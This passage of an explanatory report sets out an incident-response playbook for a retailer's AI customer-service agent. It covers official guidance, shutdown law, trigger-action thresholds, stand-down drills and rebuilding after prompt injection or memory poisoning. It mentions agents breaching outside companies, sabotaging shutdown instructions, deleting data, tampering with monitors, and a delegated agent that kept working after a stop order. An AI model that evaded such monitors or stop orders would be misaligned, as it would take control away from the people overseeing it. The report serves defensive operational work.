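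## What must a playbook contain, and how is it rehearsed?

Few companies have published their playbooks, so an operator writing its first one has to start from official guidance. Governments have published a fair amount since spring 2026. It covers most of the parts a playbook needs, but the operator has to set the thresholds.

### Official guidance

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) groups ten voluntary practices into five stages. The last column gives some of the steps National Law Review lists under them.

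| Stage | Practices | Some of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff readiness | Give agents only the access they need; build ways to block or terminate them quickly; hold drills |
| Detect | Monitoring; protecting the monitors | Define what each agent may do; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | Collecting evidence; shutting down undesired activity | Keep refused tool calls as well as completed ones; stop affected runs automatically and pause similar agents |
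| Recover | Verifying containment before resuming | Rebuild from verified copies; replay the incident against the new controls |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public | Share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders |

Some of this applies only to AI developers. A retailer that rents its model, for example, has no model weights to preserve. Planning for monitor failure or tampering matters to any operator but is easy to forget. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies want shutdown policies to cover both, as well as misbehaving agents.

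*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC and others, 2026) is closer to what the retailer needs, because much of it addresses companies that deploy agents. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US wrote it, and NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April. The agencies recommend "trigger-action protocols" that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They also recommend lowering an agent's trust score after anomalies, making it stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and testing the procedures for containing a compromised agent. The designer or operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

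The same agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The retailer's agent can open every customer's account and issue refunds, so it probably already exceeds those limits.

*Careful adoption* contains no numerical thresholds and no order of responses. The accounts of the October practices in National Law Review and The Vanguard USA mention severity scoring and shutdown policies but also give no numbers. Leaving out numbers is reasonable because thresholds depend on each agent's tools and limits, but it means a retailer can follow all the guidance and still have bad thresholds.

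An article by lawyers in National Law Review predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If that prediction is right, a retailer that departs from the practices should write down why.

### Affected third parties and identity controls

The Mitiga co-founder argues in TechRadar that the October document neglects the organisations that agents break into. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. An agent could therefore break into a retailer that runs no agents itself.

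The criticism is partly overstated, since under the practices developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including parties that weren't the final target. But the practices contain little guidance for the organisation that receives the notice. Developers should revoke only credentials "under the organization's control", so if a developer's agent has stolen one of the retailer's tokens, the retailer has to revoke it. The co-founder sensibly suggests putting notification terms in every contract with an agent vendor and making sure a developer can find the right person to contact.

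His complaint that the document's monitoring leaves out accounts and access tokens is fair, but the document's practices do include revoking credentials that an agent has accessed, and ExecutiveGov reports that it refers to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. The retailer can fill the rest of the gap with *Careful adoption*, which recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and logging every change to its privileges.

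### Pending guidance and law

NIST is considering two parts for its update of SP 800-61, according to MeriTalk. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, similar to the split that Raunak and Cihon proposed in May. NIST has set no deadlines, and its *Incident Response* page shows that Revision 3 took exactly a year to go from first public draft to final version in April 2025. Operators therefore shouldn't wait for the update before writing a playbook.

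Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. In the autumn, IT Brew still described it as an introduced bill.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill covers systems that would take more than $100 million of computing power to train and that earn their operator at least $500 million a year. After certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order, which would have to be proportionate. Officials could first tell the company to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one capability, and suspend the system only if that wasn't enough. The bill would put a form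 of graduated containment into law, with a government official choosing the level.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports proposed fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating an emergency order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that companies might do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. He also doubts that the government could use such a law quickly. That objection seems stronger, because the secretary would have to consult two other senior officials before issuing an order. Such consultation might work for an incident lasting days, but an operator would still need its own automatic first step.

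The bill wouldn't apply to the retailer, but it could apply to the company that supplies its model. An order might move the retailer's agent to an earlier version of the model or cut off its access. The playbook should therefore name a fallback, such as a staff inbox, in case the agent suddenly loses the model for any reason.

### A sample playbook

The table below is a playbook for the retailer's customer-service agent. It uses the three grades of evidence and the response matrix from earlier, so its figures are examples, and another operator would have to calculate its own. "Time limit" is how long the people notified have to respond, followed by what happens if they don't.

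| Trigger | Confidence grade | Possible harm | Automatic action | Person notified | Time limit | Evidence to save | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opens an account the message doesn't mention | One anomaly | Small | Alert | Duty manager | 30 minutes, then alert the deputy | Message; look-ups | Manager records an explanation |
| Agent tries to email customer data to an unknown address, with no earlier signal | One anomaly | Large | Hold the email; other work continues | Duty manager, then deputy | 5 minutes each, then refuse the email | Held email; source message; account records | Manager approves this one email |
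| Odd look-ups in three unrelated tasks | One anomaly, repeated | Small | Rate limit of 3 actions a minute | Duty manager, then deputy | 5 minutes each, then quarantine | Context; tool calls | Records explain each look-up |
| Two signals from different sources | Corroborated | Small | Rate limit of 3 actions a minute | Duty manager, then deputy | 5 minutes each, then quarantine | Context; tool calls; both detectors' output | Records explain both signals |
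| Two signals, then a refund request | Corroborated | Moderate | Revoke the refund tool; keep the rate limit | Duty manager, then deputy | 5 minutes each, then quarantine | As above, plus the refund request | Records explain both signals |
| Odd look-up, then an attempt to email customer data to an unknown address | Corroborated | Large | Refuse the email; end the session | Duty manager and security supervisor | 15 minutes to confirm the stop, then page the head of security | Full snapshot; memory store; tool settings | All restart checks passed |
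| Someone logs in with the decoy credential | Confirmed misuse | Any | End the session; revoke every credential the agent could read | Security supervisor | 15 minutes to confirm the stop, then page the head of security | As above, plus login records | All restart checks passed |
| A call with the agent's token comes from an unknown network address | Confirmed misuse | Any | End the session; revoke every token stored in the same place | Security supervisor | 15 minutes to confirm the stop, then page the head of security | Identity and payment logs; full snapshot | All restart checks passed; new tokens in a rebuilt store |
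| Refunds to one customer reach $500 in an hour or $1,000 in a day | None (fixed limit) | Moderate | Hold further refunds to that customer | Duty manager | 1 hour, then refuse | Refund history; messages | Manager approves each refund |
| A monitor stops reporting, or its log has a gap | None (fault in a control) | Any | Hold refunds and emails containing customer data | Duty manager and on-call engineer | 30 minutes, then page the head of customer service | Last complete log; gateway settings | Monitor detects a test event |

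The rate-limited sessions keep working while the manager investigates, although their 14% probability of compromise is above the 3.8% threshold for holding an agent. That threshold is for an agent doing 50 units of harm a minute. If the rate limit cuts the agent from 60 actions a minute to 3, and harm falls in proportion, the agent does 2.5 units of harm a minute and the threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 2.5), or 44%. After ten minutes without an answer, it makes sense to move the queue to a new session, because quarantining the old one then interrupts little work.

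The new session should start with the memory store switched off and without the suspicious message. If staff can't tell which message caused the trouble, they should take over the queue themselves.

When a monitor fails, software holds the risky actions but leaves any decision to stop every session to the head of customer service.

A complete playbook needs more than a table like this. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) lists nine topics for a response policy, including who makes decisions, how to reproduce an incident, how to handle evidence and who revises the procedures. Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, an investor in technology for US intelligence agencies, recommends a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks.

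The retailer should attach to the playbook a list of names, telephone numbers and what each person is authorized to do, and an inventory of agents, tools and credentials that shows where to revoke each one. The playbook also needs vendor contacts, draft notices to customers, and instructions for reversing refunds and cancelling scheduled messages.

### When saving evidence and stopping harm conflict

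As in a quarantine, the tool gateway should block the agent's calls before anyone copies its state. Ending the session adds a step that destroys evidence, because killing the process erases the context from the host's memory, so that step goes last. For the session that read the 9:40 email, the order would be:

1. The tool gateway refuses new calls from the session and from any agent it delegated work to.
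2. The host pauses the harness without ending it.
3. A separate program copies the context, pending calls, scheduled messages, memory store and tool settings to storage the agent can't write to.
4. The identity provider revokes the agent's credentials, and staff cancel the scheduled messages.
5. The host ends the process.

If an outsider may have copied the agent's token, staff revoke it before taking other steps. This loses no evidence, since the identity provider keeps its own log. Staff also have to act first on any message due to go out in the next minute, and should copy it before cancelling it.

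Sometimes responders can stop an agent only by killing its process, for example when the harness does all its own checking. Suppose a snapshot to preserve evidence takes 20 seconds, and the agent keeps making one call a second in the meantime. If those 20 calls could send out customer data, responders should kill the process at once and accept the loss of evidence, but if the calls could only save drafts, they should take the snapshot first.

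Continuous logging makes that choice much easier. If the gateway records every message and call as it happens, killing the process loses only data that never passed through the gateway. The October practices call for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to the logs.

Responders may also want to let a hijacked agent continue to learn what its instructions are. Brennen calls this choice "surveillance vs. interdiction" and wants the policy to cover it. A third option, often available for agents, is to stop the real session and run a copy with imitation tools and invented customers. The copy may behave differently, so it can't replace the original record.

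Organisations also have to keep evidence long enough to investigate a breach that is confirmed months later. According to the Mitiga co-founder, Google took about four months to confirm that one of its models had breached three companies, which is longer than the 90 days many organisations keep logs. But complete records contain customers' addresses and complaints, and MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop saw a conflict between keeping such records and protecting the information in them. The retailer might keep tool-call and identity logs for a year and full contexts for 30 days, and suspend deletion as soon as anyone opens an incident. It should check that schedule against its privacy duties beforehand.

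The company that supplies the model will hold some of the evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to provide evidence. Without them, the retailer may learn only which model version it was using.

### Why memory and tool settings are rebuilt before a restart

Deleting the 9:40 email doesn't remove a note that the agent wrote after reading it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a scenario in which a dormant instruction sits in shared memory or an add-on until a later message activates it. Replacing the model leaves a malicious add-on in place, and an ordinary rollback may restore the dormant instruction. An agent that still carries the instruction can also reinfect agents the operator has already rebuilt.

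Matsuoka found no public case of the whole scenario, although researchers had demonstrated its parts separately. One surviving note is enough to compromise the next session, so the argument for rebuilding holds even without the whole scenario.

The retailer can reinstall the harness and tool settings from verified copies. Memory is harder to restore, because there may be no verified copy and the first bad entry may be older than the first alert. If each entry records the message it came from, staff can delete everything derived from the suspect messages. Otherwise, it seems safer to start with an empty store and put back only entries that someone has checked.

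The agent may also have left things outside its own systems. The Mitiga co-founder advises searching for new connected apps, published software packages, code changes and notes for other agents. Mail-forwarding rules would be another likely place to check.

The restart checks for the retailer's agent are then:

- Staff have rebuilt the harness, tool settings and memory, and issued new credentials.
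- They have searched the connected systems for anything the agent left behind.
- The monitors, logs, permission limits and stop function all pass a test.
- The new controls stop a replay of the incident.
- The security supervisor has signed a note of the remaining risk.

Staff can run a replay in two ways. They can send the recorded calls through the gateway again, which tests the gateway's rules and gives the same result each time. They can also give the original email to the rebuilt agent in a closed environment. This tests the model as well, but one clean run is weak evidence. If the agent still followed the hidden instruction one time in five, staff would need 14 runs for at least a 95% chance of seeing it happen (the chance of missing it in all 14 is 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4%).

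*Careful adoption* recommends giving a newly deployed agent access in phases, and the same approach suits a restart. The retailer could allow only look-ups and draft replies on the first day, then add outgoing email, then refunds.

### Tabletop exercises

Before any exercise, the retailer saves a dated copy of the playbook so that nobody can adjust the thresholds to fit the result. It should save the gateway's actual settings at the same time and compare them with the playbook. If the playbook allows three actions a minute and the gateway allows thirty, staff have found a fault before the exercise starts.

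In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented incident without touching any systems. In-Q-Tel's version is a 60-minute role-play. A 2024 CISA exercise on AI incidents took four hours and focused on how companies and government would share information, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*.

In the retailer's exercise, a facilitator might tell participants that the gateway held an email at 9:41, that the duty manager hasn't answered by 9:46, and that the deputy is on a plane. At each point, the participants say what the playbook requires and who has the authority to decide. Later, the facilitator adds that the model's supplier has reported a leak of access tokens. Someone then has to find out whether the contract requires the supplier to identify the leaked tokens.

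At least one rehearsal scenario should turn out to be a false alarm, or participants will learn that shutting everything down is always right. Another should involve no attacker. Brennen cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% were unintentional. Those figures predate today's agents, but agents still make mistakes while unattended, as in the PocketOS deletion.

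Tabletop exercises are inexpensive and good at exposing confusion about who has authority, but they can't test whether the gateway will refuse a call. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cybersecurity by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, argues that checklists and response plans aren't enough without realistic exercises.

### Live drills

In a live drill, staff stage an attack on a running agent. The retailer could set up invented customers, plant a harmless instruction in a test message and use its own mailbox as the outside address. The responders shouldn't know when the drill will happen. One person who isn't responding should know and be able to call it off if it affects real customers or a real incident begins.

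A drill should include many healthy sessions as well as attacks, because otherwise it can't test for false alarms. It should also include a deliberate failure, such as a switched-off monitor or an unreachable duty manager. If the retailer uses a second AI agent as the attacker, it should keep that agent in a closed environment. NIST, the NSA and CISA advise using AI to attack the controls only where actions beyond the assigned task couldn't harm critical systems.

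### The stand-down drill

A live drill tests the whole response, while a stand-down drill tests only whether the agent stops. Homeland Security News Wire describes the stand-down drill as a check that an agent told to stand down can no longer reach systems and has stopped acting. According to the article, organisations should run the drill with agents working as a team, and give agents no system access until they pass.

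To make the drill hard enough, the retailer should start with work that could survive the stop. One agent delegates a task to another, schedules an email for noon and requests a refund. Staff then give the stop order at 10:00 and check four things:

- Every tool refuses a harmless test call made with the old credentials.
- The second agent has stopped too.
- The host hasn't restarted the process.
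- The mail and payment systems show no further actions.

The last check has to use the mail and payment systems' own records, because neither the agent's statement that it has stopped nor a green light on the control panel is proof that it has. Staff should keep watching until after the longest token and the longest cache have expired and the last scheduled action has come due. If tokens last an hour and an email is scheduled for noon, a drill that ends at 10:05 would miss a token that still works and an email that still goes out.

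Requiring agents to pass the drill before they get any access is strict but practical, because the retailer can run it with imitation tools. A pass applies only to the configuration tested, so a new tool or a new way of delegating work requires another drill.

### Measuring the results

Suppose the retailer runs a live drill with 5 attacked sessions and 40 healthy ones. The results below are invented.

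| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to contain | From the first harmful attempt to the last action completed by the agent or any agent it started | Median 48 seconds; longest 61 minutes |
| Actions completed after the stop order | Actions that the receiving systems carried out after the order, including scheduled ones | 0, 0, 2, 3 and 41 |
| False containments | Healthy sessions restricted, as a share of all healthy sessions | 3 of 40 |
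| Missed escalations | Required pages that no authorised person acknowledged in time, as a share of all required pages | 2 of 9 |

In the slowest case, a second agent kept working for an hour with a token that nobody had revoked. The median time to contain still looks good, so the retailer should always report the worst case alongside it. It should also split the time into detection, decision and enforcement, because delays in each have different remedies. Japan AISI evaluates AI systems by how well operators can observe and contain them, and the detection and enforcement times give rough measures of these two abilities, respectively.

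The number of actions an agent takes after the stop order is a poor measure of harm unless staff also record what the actions were, since one email may do more harm than forty-one look-ups. The count excludes reversals made by the responders' own software.

No measure is useful alone, because a team could cut its time to contain by ending every session at the first anomaly, or eliminate false containments by never restricting anything. The share of a drill's alarms that were real is also meaningless, because the retailer chose how many attacks to stage.

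With numbers this small, the rates are very uncertain. Three false containments in 40 sessions are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 20%. Detecting all five attacks is compatible with missing up to 45% of similar ones.

### From results to the next version

The retailer can fix faults in the response process without gathering more evidence. The second agent kept working because the stop order didn't cover delegated agents, so the retailer should extend the order to them the same day and repeat the stand-down drill. The two missed escalations may need different fixes. If one page went to someone who had left the company, the retailer needs to correct the contact list, and if the other reached a deputy who was asleep, it needs to change the rota.

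Staff should look for a common cause of the three false containments before raising the threshold. If all three customers had written from a second email address that wasn't on file, a higher threshold would make the rule less effective against real leaks without solving the problem. Letting customers register a second address would be better, using a check that the agent can't carry out or approve.

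The retailer can then run the revised rule in shadow mode, where the gateway records what the rule would have done but takes no action. Ordinary traffic provides far more healthy sessions than a drill can. If the rule would have restricted none of 300 healthy sessions, the retailer can be about 95% confident that it would restrict fewer than 1% of healthy sessions overall. The rule still needs a live drill, because shadow mode can't show how an agent behaves after a refusal.

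Near misses should lead to changes too. The October practices define a "near-miss" as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The retailer can apply the idea more broadly by reviewing every held email that turned out to contain stolen data, even though nothing leaked.

Other changes to the system make a playbook out of date. If the retailer raises the refund limit from $200 to $500, for example, the thresholds for restricting refunds should fall. A new model may set off the detectors more or less often. Whoever approves such a change should have to confirm that someone has recalculated the affected rows.

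Each new version needs a date, an owner and a short record of what changed and why. The retailer should keep the old versions, because anyone investigating an incident from March will need the rules that were in force then.
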